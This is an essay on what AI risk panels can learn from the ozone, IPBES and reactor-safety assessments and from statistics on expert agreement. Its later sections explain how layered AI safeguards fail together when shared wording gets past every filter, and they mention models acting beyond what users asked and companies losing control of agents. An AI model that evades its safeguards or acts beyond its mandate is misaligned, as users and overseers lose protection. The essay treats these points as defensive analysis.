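A separate group, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, examined whether industry could manage without each chemical. Its committees included many engineers from the companies that used CFCs, who could answer that question when atmospheric chemists could not. European producers had argued that substitutes did not exist or cost too much, but several users found their own. AT&T, for example, helped develop a circuit-board cleaning fluid made from citrus fruit. The producers joined the search for substitutes once they expected the market for CFCs to disappear. A 1989 assessment in the archive of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, drew heavily on a study of the substitutes' safety that fifteen CFC manufacturers had sponsored.

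A later NOAA assessment found that the combined amount of ozone-depleting gases in the lower atmosphere had peaked in about 1994 and begun to fall. Governments could therefore see that the treaty had begun to reduce the cause of the damage within seven years, long before the ozone layer could recover.

Benedick, who had a personal stake in the treaty, calls science the indispensable element in its success. But an alliance of about 500 American companies had accepted the idea of international controls a year before the signing. The same scientific advice might have achieved much less if industry had united against controls.

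### How IPBES arrived at a million species

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012, and they approve its summaries as they do the IPCC's. The IPBES global assessment of May 2019 took three years, involved more than 450 authors and contributors, and drew on about 15,000 sources, according to Defenders of Wildlife's *IPBES Biodiversity Status Assessment Summary* (2021). Newspapers around the world focused on its finding that about a million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction.

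The calculation is short. Purvis, in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*, sets it out. Andy Purvis, a biologist at the Natural History Museum in London, had worked on the figure. It needs three inputs:

- **The number of species.** Scientists have named about 1.7 million animals and plants. IPBES took a total of 8.1 million from a 2011 study, which had found regular ratios between the numbers of species, genera, families and larger groups in well-known parts of the living world, and used them to estimate the rest.
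- **The threatened share in well-studied groups.** The Red List, which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) maintains, classes about 25 per cent of the species in these groups as threatened.
- **The threatened share of insects.** Data on insects are sparse, and existing estimates ran from 10 to 15 per cent. IPBES used 10 per cent.

Adding 10% of 5.5 million insect species to 25% of 2.6 million other species gives 1.2 million, which IPBES rounded to one million. Changing the insect share by one percentage point changes the total by 55,000 species.

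| Share of insects threatened | Threatened insects | Other threatened species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 650,000 | 650,000 |
| 5% | 275,000 | 650,000 | 925,000 |
| 10% (IPBES) | 550,000 | 650,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 15% | 825,000 | 650,000 | 1,475,000 |
| 25% | 1,375,000 | 650,000 | 2,025,000 |

Purvis describes insects as three-quarters of all species, though 5.5 million is only 68 per cent of 8.1 million. Using three-quarters would give about 1.1 million threatened species, so the slip makes little difference. The total number of species matters much more, and Purvis says most careful recent estimates are between 5 and 20 million. If the proportions stayed the same, the number of threatened species would be between about 0.7 and 3 million.

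### The critics and the replies

Lyons (2019), in *One million species facing extinction?*, asked what proportion of known species the million represented. The question is awkward because the million includes species nobody has named. Reason's *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct* counted only about 3,680 threatened species in the groups IPBES had singled out, such as amphibians, corals and sharks. It attributed 600,000 of the million to the assumption about insects.

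Purvis, in *A million threatened species?*, replied that the IUCN had assessed nearly 100,000 species, had found over 27,000 of them threatened, and had never claimed that its list was complete. Leaving out unnamed species would mean treating them as safe, but they are probably in more danger than named ones because they tend to live in smaller areas. The IUCN had also publicly approved of this use of its data, although critics claimed that it warns against it. Critics pointed out that scientists had recorded fewer than 900 extinctions since 1500. Purvis answered that declaring a species extinct takes a thorough search of everywhere it might live, which few species ever get.

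These are good replies, but the critics were right that the insect figure is weak. It accounts for nearly half the total, and IPBES called it a "tentative estimate", as Mother Jones (2019) reported. The evidence came from dragonflies worldwide and from bees, butterflies and some beetles in Europe, but most insects live outside Europe. Still, the conclusion that hundreds of thousands of species are threatened does not depend on insects.

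"Threatened" also covers a wide range of danger. The mildest of its three Red List categories requires at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a century. If all million species were in that category, we would expect at least 100,000 of them to go extinct in that time. That would be a disaster, but it is a different claim from the million extinctions in *Reason*'s headline.

IPBES made the argument worse by publishing the summary before the full report. Journalists and researchers had to ask Purvis where the number came from, and he explained it on the panel's website. A draft from earlier in 2019 had given a range of half a million to a million, which would have shown readers that the figure was rough. Printing three lines of arithmetic beside the final number would also have shown this, and critics could have disputed the insect estimate from the start.

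### Putting a value on nature

IPBES also had a dispute about how to describe nature. Since the 1990s many ecologists and economists had used the term "ecosystem services", which is in the panel's name. A wetland that filters water, for example, may save a town the price of a treatment plant. In 2018 Sandra Díaz, an Argentine ecologist who co-chaired the global assessment, and other IPBES experts argued in *Science* for a broader idea, "nature's contributions to people". They thought the older approach relied too much on ecology and economics, and left out people who do not think of a forest as a supplier of services. Their scheme includes harms, such as disease, as well as benefits, and treats culture as affecting how people see both.

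Researchers who had developed the older approach objected, including Leon Braat, the editor of the journal *Ecosystem Services*. They said their field had studied cultural and non-monetary values for years, and that a new vocabulary would confuse officials who had only just learned the old one. Díaz and her colleagues presented their scheme as an extension of the older approach, which could still be used within it.

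Each side had a different reader in mind. A finance ministry can put the cost of a treatment plant into a budget, while people who hold a river sacred will reject a report that puts a price on it. IPBES needs both readers, but changing the terms partway through a series of assessments makes the reports harder to compare.

The same wish for breadth led IPBES to use evidence from Indigenous and local communities, including observations from places where few scientists work. Wicked Leeks' *One million species face extinction threat* describes this as a first for such a study. Indigenous peoples own, manage, use or occupy at least a quarter of the world's land, and IPBES found that nature is generally declining more slowly there than elsewhere. That finding is directly relevant to decisions about who should control land, and the panel would have had little legitimacy in making it if it had ignored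 the people concerned.

It also made the work harder. A fishing community may judge a river by the size of its catch and a herding community may judge pasture by the health of its animals, and there is no common unit for combining the two. Reviewers can't check an elder's memory of a forest as they would check a published data set, and consulting people properly takes time. None of this evidence was used to calculate the panel's most famous number, the million species, which still rests on conventional data.

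### Which case does AI resemble?

Ozone advisers dealt with a small number of producers and one main cause, chlorine, that scientists could measure in parts per billion. Once substitutes appeared, governments could ban ozone-depleting chemicals without asking people to give up refrigerators. For biodiversity, by contrast, Purvis lists five causes of decline: changes in the use of land and sea, hunting and harvesting, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Their importance varies from place to place, and farmers cannot replace land as easily as engineers replaced a cleaning fluid. A count of threatened species is also a poor measure of the state of a particular forest, so success in one place may not show up in any global figure.

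AI is like ozone in that a few companies build the leading models, so governments know whom to regulate. The harms are more like biodiversity loss. They range from fraud to lost jobs, they depend on how millions of people use the models, and no single number tracks them. Computing power is easier to measure than most things about AI, but two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in what they can do. General-purpose models also have no ready substitute, although a simpler program may be enough for a particular job.

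The ozone treaty's division of labour would be worth copying. The same 40 people on the UN panel assess both the dangers of AI and the ways of managing them. A separate panel could examine which safeguards are practical and what they cost, and engineers from AI companies would be more useful there than in judging how dangerous their employers' products are. It should also include people from the hospitals, banks and public offices that use the models, since CFC users found substitutes that the producers had said were not available.

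## What happened when nuclear safety experts put numbers on rare accidents?

In the early 1970s, American nuclear engineers had to estimate how often a core melt would happen, although no commercial reactor of the type they were building had experienced one. In a core melt, the uranium fuel overheats and can release large amounts of radioactivity. The country's large reactors had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, that record could show only that melts happened less than about once in 67 reactor-years. With 100 reactors in operation, that rate would still allow more than one melt a year.

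The engineers turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a system will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts. This let them estimate the chance of a core melt, which nobody had seen, from more familiar failures, such as those of pumps. Until then, designers had tried to make reactors safe without calculating probabilities. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they chose a set of accidents that a plant had to survive, designed it cautiously, and relied on several layers of protection.

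### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens next. At each safety system the tree splits into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the frequency of the outcome at its end.

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 years. The reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the fuel cool, and each fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the fuel melts once in a million years:

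1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 per year

The figure for each pump comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It joins causes with "or" where any one of them is enough, and with "and" where several must occur together. Say a pump delivers no water if it is broken (4 times in 1,000), if a maintenance worker has left its valve shut (5 in 1,000) or if it has no power (1 in 1,000). The chance that the pump delivers no water is roughly the sum of these, 10 in 1,000 or 1 in 100.

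Now suppose that both pumps use the same power supply. When the supply fails, both pumps fail, so multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong answer. The pair fails about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. The rate of core melts rises from 1 to about 11 in a million years, although each pump is as reliable as before. Adding a third pump on the same supply would reduce the rate only to about 10, while giving the second pump its own supply would bring it back to 1.

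Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its probability is easy to calculate once an analyst notices that the pumps share a supply. An analyst who misses the connection will get an answer that is too low by a factor of eleven, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, a US agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the first large study of this kind in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. A new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over the regulatory work in January 1975 and published the final report that October.

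The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, that meant a one in 200 chance each year of a melt somewhere in the United States. To estimate deaths, the study worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. It estimated that the most likely kind of melt would kill nobody, because the building around the reactor would trap most of the radioactivity.

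In the executive summary, they compared reactors with other dangers. They estimated that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people once in a million years, compared with once in 25 years for a hurricane and once in 2,000 years for a plane crash. They remarked that the reactor figure was the same as for a meteorite striking an American population centre.

The comparison with meteorites counted only people who would die soon after the accident, so it left out cancers that would develop later. Elsewhere in the summary, the team estimated that a severe accident, with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, would cause 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That could mean several thousand cases in all.

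Rasmussen's team thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. That would put the true rate of core melts between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor per year. They acknowledged they could not prove they had considered every possible accident, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much.

### What the reviewers found

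Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall complained about the executive summary. In 1977 the commission asked Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study with six other specialists. Some members had criticised the study and others had defended it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) considered the method sound but found the error bounds "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimate for core melts was too high or too low, or how much wider the bounds should have been.

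One reason was how Rasmussen's team treated failures with a shared cause. When they had no data on how often parts fail together, they calculated a low and a high bound and picked a point in between. For example, they estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion, which was the low bound. For the high bound, the team assumed that 1 failure in 100 would affect all three rods, which gave 1 in a million. They then multiplied the two bounds and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion.

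An ordinary average of the same bounds would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher. Nothing about control rods made either average more correct. Lewis and colleagues wrote that this arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and recommended publishing only the bounds in such cases, provided they were narrow enough to be useful.

They also questioned how the team had dealt with a real accident. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker accidentally started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire damaged several safety systems that designers had treated as independent, partly because the builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves and were relying on a pump that was not meant for the job. They got the valves working in time and shut the reactor down safely.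 The study had not counted fire among the important causes of accidents.

Rasmussen's team calculated in an appendix that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of leading to a core melt. The last four valves had failed because the tank of compressed air they shared had run out, but the team treated their failure as a random event that could have happened at any time, with a 63 per cent chance of happening earlier than it did. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have about a one in seven chance of going 500 miles on the next.

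Shared causes also reduce the number of warnings before a melt. In the example with two pumps, separate power supplies would lead to about 200 pipe breaks in which only one pump failed for every one in which both did, and engineers could learn from each of these near misses. With a shared supply, there would be only about 16 near misses for every melt. Lewis and colleagues argued more generally that a chain of independent failures gives people many chances to learn before the whole chain occurs.

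Other errors made the study overestimate the risk. Staff at Browns Ferry had prevented a core melt by improvising, but the study generally gave operators little credit for improvisation. Rasmussen's team also used some of regulators' usual cautious assumptions. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which defended the study using work by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. But it also concluded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, so even the study's defenders thought Rasmussen had been overconfident.

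One member of the review group, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already proved. Experience could rule out only rates far above Rasmussen's one in 20,000, so nearly all of the reassurance in his figure came from the trees.

### Withdrawal, and Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had publicly praised the study in 1975 as "soundly based and impressive", but it accepted the criticism in a statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress on 18 January. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. It also told staff to send out copies of the study only with the Lewis review attached.

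Science News' *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979) appeared nine days later. Its title was only half right, because in the same statement the commission supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment where the data were good enough. Lewis wanted this too, and said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had recommended using the method to direct research and regulation towards the real weaknesses in reactors.

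On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and rules still did not reflect the team's finding.

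The study was therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often. It had already led to at least one repair. The team had traced the largest share of the melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way, and by 1978 the problem had been fixed at the affected reactors. The valve would probably have been near the top of the list whether the true melt rate was one in 20,000 or one in 5,000, so the exact rate hardly mattered for finding the fault.

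According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, official inquiries into the Three Mile Island accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the commission's chairman described risk assessment as important for licensing, new rules, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, argues that the method became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

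The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later produced a study to update and extend Rasmussen's. In June 1989 it set up a committee of American and foreign experts to review the new study, because the results would play a significant part in carrying out the commission's policy on severe accidents. The commission now calls probabilistic risk assessment "one of our most powerful tools".

Critics say the inputs are still too favourable. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* argues that plant assessments assume operators always follow the safety rules, although inspectors report more than a thousand violations a year. It also objects that the assessments treat the steel vessel around the core as unbreakable, although the Yankee Rowe plant closed because its vessel had become brittle. Most violations presumably have little effect on the chance of a meltdown, but assuming there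 are none makes the estimate too low.

### Predicted and actual core melts

By the end of 2011, power reactors around the world had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in March 2011. At Rasmussen's rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number would have been 0.7, or 3.6 at the top of his stated range.

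| What to count | Severe core damage | Reactor-years to 2011 | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor worldwide | 5 | about 14,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | about 14,500 | 1 in 4,800 |
| United States only | 1 | about 3,700 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Rasmussen's estimate | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |

The accident record looks four to seven times worse than the estimate, but people disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Rasmussen's team had examined two American reactors, each a different water-cooled type. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core, which the study did not cover. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were American designs closely related to one of the two the team had examined.

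Fukushima can also be counted as either one accident or three. A single tsunami flooded the backup power for three reactors, much as the failure of the shared supply disables both pumps in the example. A statistician would usually treat the three meltdowns as one event because they had the same cause, but the emergency workers had to deal with three damaged reactors at once. Rasmussen's team had concluded that earthquakes and similar outside events added almost nothing to the total risk, which Lewis and colleagues doubted.

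Today's reactors may also be safer than the record suggests. After each accident, regulators required new equipment and training, so the years before Three Mile Island are a poor guide to the present. But the count leaves out several partial meltdowns in early experimental and gas-cooled reactors.

Even if everyone agreed that there had been three accidents, chance would leave the true rate very uncertain. Three accidents in 14,500 reactor-years are consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any true rate between about one in 1,650 and one in 23,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate is just inside that range. The record of more than half a century of nuclear power suggests that he was too optimistic but does not quite prove it.

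His team made a clearer mistake in choosing which harm to count. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes around Fukushima, but nobody died of acute radiation sickness. Counting only early deaths, as the meteorite comparison did, would make the accident look almost harmless.

### Could the method work for AI?

Regulators have begun to ask AI developers for something similar. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess risks with "state of the art" modelling, but does not specify what qualifies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on this. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and focuses on catastrophic misuse and parts of the risk of losing control of AI.

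Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system can fail. Rasmussen's team had good reason to think their list was nearly complete, because they knew where all the radioactivity was, knew that a large release required the fuel to melt, and understood the physics of melting. Serious AI accidents don't all pass through one step like melting. A general-purpose model could help a criminal break into a bank, give a hospital a wrong answer that looks right, or take actions that its user never asked for. Analysts would need a separate tree of possible failures for each of these, and the next model may be able to do things that no existing tree covers.

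AI also has no parts with known failure rates. Where nuclear data were scarce, Rasmussen's team could use figures for pumps and valves from other industries, which Lewis and colleagues thought was usually reasonable. No such figures exist for the billions of numbers inside a model, so an assessor has to measure how often a whole safeguard fails. Like other test results, that measurement may not hold for the next version.

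Shared causes of failure are likely to be a bigger problem for AI safeguards than for reactors. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds one filter for requests and another for answers. If each safeguard independently misses 1 dangerous request in 100, one in a million gets past all three. But the filters may be language models trained on much the same text as the main model, so wording that gets past one may get past the others. If 1 request in 1,000 gets past all three for this reason, the failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than if the safeguards were independent. People will also look for wording that works and share it. Rasmussen's team left sabotage, the comparable risk for reactors, out of its estimates because it had no way to calculate it.

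### Attempts so far

Jackson and colleagues describe several ways of adapting the method. One, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others, replaces the parts list with a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors examine how each item could lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to see what would make them possible. They place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it an exact probability, and record their assumptions.

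A panel could check the result, and when the data are poor, bands avoid the false precision of a figure with several decimal places. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so this is not an independent endorsement. Systematic headings do not guarantee that assessors will think of every important hazard, and two teams could fill in the same form and put the same risk in different bands.

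Cybersecurity analysts take another approach, estimating how often attackers will try, how often they will succeed and how much each success will cost. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year against a group of companies and 2 per cent succeed, giving 20 break-ins. A new model that triples the success rate would raise that to 60. If it also made attacks cheap enough that criminals tried three times as often, the total would be 180. An analyst who updated only the success rate would miss two-thirds of the break-ins. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts designed these methods for human attackers, whose abilities change fairly slowly.

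A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Analysts can update it with new test results or incident reports. But a step that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions may require over 1,000 separate probabilities. Experts have to supply many of these, and they often struggle to give figures that match how often things happen.

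Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. One uses these networks to set limits on acceptable risk. The other maps each scenario from hazard to harm, then estimates its likelihood and severity. They do not offer a complete model of any threat. Their main contribution is a list of questions that researchers would have to settle first, such as how to check a model's predictions and who should keep it up to date.

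### Should anyone try?

Supporters of putting numbers on AI risks can point out that reactor engineers also began with poor data and an accident that had not yet happened. Companies and governments already have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and anyone who does so without estimating the risk is still guessing. Writing the guess down lets other people see which step they disagree with and compare precautions, which is difficult when one report calls a danger "serious" and another "significant". The reactor study led to safety improvements even though its headline figure was unreliable.

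Opponents can point to how officials used that headline figure. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to reassure the public. Rasmussen's calculations let it compare the risk with that of meteorites, and people remembered the comparison better than the uncertainty behind it. An AI company that wants to release a model has a similar motive. It could choose favourable assumptions at a dozen steps, none of them clearly wrong, and arrive at a risk that sounds negligible. Outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Even 14,500 reactor-years of experience were not enough to settle whether Rasmussen was too optimistic, so outsiders will learn very little from a model's year or two in use about an accident that its developer expects once in 10,000 years.

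The opponents are right about overall probabilities, at least for general-purpose models. Nobody knows enough to say that such a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and an assessment body that published such a figure probably couldn't control how people used it. Trees can still help to find weaknesses, as the supporters argue. Where data were lacking, Lewis and colleagues recommended using them to map how accidents might unfold, without pressure to put numbers on what nobody could measure.

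More limited uses of AI can support more exact numbers. The tax office in the earlier example, which sorts its post with one fixed version of a model, can measure the model's mistakes, how often a clerk catches them, and whether the clerk tends to miss the same difficult letters as the model. Those figures would work quite well in a small event tree.

For everything else, an AI panel could adapt the instructions that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its staff in January 1979. The staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs if they took account of the Lewis group's criticisms, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Similarly, a panel might find that adding a monitor built on a different model protects users better than adding a third copy of the existing one, without claiming to know how many attacks either would stop.

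## When is agreement among experts good evidence?

When a panel cannot calculate a risk, it can still ask experts what they think. If most of them agree, a government has to decide how much weight to give their agreement. The strength of that evidence depends more on how the experts reached their views than on how many experts there are.

Suppose 41 experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all took the answer from the same study, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single expert.

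Experts on real panels are only partly independent of one another. AI researchers read the same benchmark scores, so a faulty benchmark misleads many of them in the same direction. Many also trained in the same few laboratories and picked up the same assumptions there. Incentives can also bias them in the same direction, for instance when a whole field's funding depends on AI seeming powerful or dangerous.

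### Forty experts who count as three

Statisticians can work out how many independent experts a panel is worth. Say each of n experts estimates a quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent experts would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

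m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. For 40 experts (the size of the UN panel on AI) and a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 40 / 12.7, or about three.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 40 experts | 400 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
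| 0 | 10 | 40 | 400 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent experts. Adding experts averages away their individual errors, but *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) points out that the error due to correlation stays constant however large the group grows. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 40 experts to 400 adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent expert. Keeping the 40 experts and reducing the correlation to 0.1 adds the equivalent of about five.

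The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, because measuring the correlation requires questions with known answers. Researchers have such questions for AI models that mark other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had errors that correlated at 0.39 on average, so together they provided about as much evidence as two independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one for independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families.

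Human experts may be more or less alike than these models, but the remedy is similar. A panel gains more from adding someone who learned the subject in a different way than from adding another colleague of its existing members. It also helps if members write down their estimates before any discussion, as the IPCC advises, because members who have talked start to share each other's mistakes.

### Consensus or a record of disagreement?

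Discussion makes experts less independent, but it also lets them find errors. In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote the work on climate scientists' caution, argues that people should trust a scientific consensus because many scientists with different backgrounds have tried to find fault with the claim and failed. One of her examples is the Harvard doctor Edward Clarke's theory, from the 1870s, that higher education damaged women's fertility. Clarke had little evidence beyond seven patients. Women doctors such as Mary Putnam Jacobi attacked the theory but had little standing in the profession. By Oreskes's argument, agreement deserves much less trust when the people who agree have excluded their most likely critics.

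Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, thinks advisers should often present several reasonable conclusions, with the assumptions behind each, instead of a single answer. *Keep It Complex* (2010) calls this "plural and conditional" advice. He points to studies of the environmental costs of different sources of electricity. Each study gives a fairly narrow range, but together they could justify almost any ranking. A committee that picked one ranking would be hiding a choice of assumptions that ministers ought to make.

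In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore give another reason to be suspicious of unanimity. When everyone signs, outsiders cannot tell whether the doubters changed their minds or just gave up. They argue that a group may be more credible if a minority says openly that it still disagrees, but that it got a fair hearing and accepts the result as the group's position.

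Lobbyists may exploit published dissent. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer, and a report that gave each view a paragraph would have helped them. Stating how many experts hold each view, and why, reduces this danger, but neither of the AI panels does so. The count will show near-unanimity on a well-tested claim, and Oreskes wants governments to know about such agreement. It would show a wide split on the probability that people will lose control of AI, and Stirling's approach is more honest in that case.

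A panel that decides every question by majority can also contradict itself, as *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains. Suppose three experts consider whether AI agents will work unsupervised for months by 2030, and whether a company will then lose control of one.

| | Agents will work unsupervised for months | If they do, a company will lose control of one | A company will lose control of one |
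|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but most accept the first premise, most accept the second, and most reject the conclusion. A panel that voted on its report sentence by sentence could therefore publish three claims that can't all be true. It would do better to set out the experts' whole arguments and say how many experts accept each one.

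### Could a conference form a consensus on AI?

A summary of research can report that five studies point one way and three the other. To form a consensus, researchers have to argue about why the studies differ and see whether they can agree on an answer. Bommasani thinks the International AI Safety Report should stick to summarising, because that already takes over a hundred people many months. He wants NeurIPS, the AI conference, to take on forming a consensus.

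He suggests starting with cheap trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions throughout the year, and the conference could invite papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after them.

Two of his candidate questions are narrow and matter to regulators. EU law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed on which tests qualify. They also disagree about whether governments should decide which models to regulate based on the computing power used to train them.

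Agreement among the more than 16,000 people at NeurIPS's 2024 meeting would be weaker evidence than their number suggests, because so many of them use the same methods and data. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends on the AI industry for much of its funding and some of its leadership, but he thinks it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. A reviewer can step aside from a friend's paper, but if researchers had to step aside from questions about regulating their employers, a large part of the field would be excluded.

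Bommasani also concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme outcomes, as when its 2007 sea-level range left out some possible ice loss, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He answers that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. That seems right, and the surveys are the best part of his plan. They would record what researchers thought before hearing each other's views, which a consensus statement conceals, and whether the debate changed anyone's mind.

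### Testing the experts

A panel can also test its experts and give more weight to those who do well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1988. It is a kind of expert elicitation, a structured method for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Colson and Cooke (2018) set out the steps in *Expert Elicitation*.

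Each expert answers the questions the panel cares about and some calibration questions from the same field. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. One calibration question in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

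The organisers then score the ranges on their statistical accuracy and on how informative they are. In ten questions, a good expert's ranges should miss the true value about once. Such an expert has a 7 per cent chance of missing three or more times, and only a 0.2 per cent chance of missing five or more times. Cooke uses a probability of this kind as the accuracy score. They also score informativeness because anyone can be accurate by saying that a proportion lies between 0 and 100 per cent.

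Each expert's weight is their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. Accuracy scores vary far more between experts than information scores do, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving precise estimates.

Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies between 2006 and early 2015 were statistically accurate. Luck does not seem to explain the differences between experts. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, and the shuffled panels did not reproduce the gaps between good and bad experts seen in the real ones.

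### Do the weights help?

The simpler alternative to Cooke's method is to give every expert equal weight. Cooke and colleagues compared the two in 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80 per cent of the calibration questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Cooke's method scored higher in 42 of the 49 studies. It had slightly lower statistical accuracy than equal weighting, but its ranges were much narrower.

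How a panel combines its experts' answers also matters. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Combining their full probability distributions is better, because the result covers both original ranges. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, while combining their full distributions gave a middle estimate close to the true figure of 200.

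Across 570 predictions, the simple average of experts' middle estimates had errors about 1.65 times as large as those of Cooke's weighted combination, and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted combination of experts' full probability distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were and using the answers properly, which a panel could do without grading its experts.

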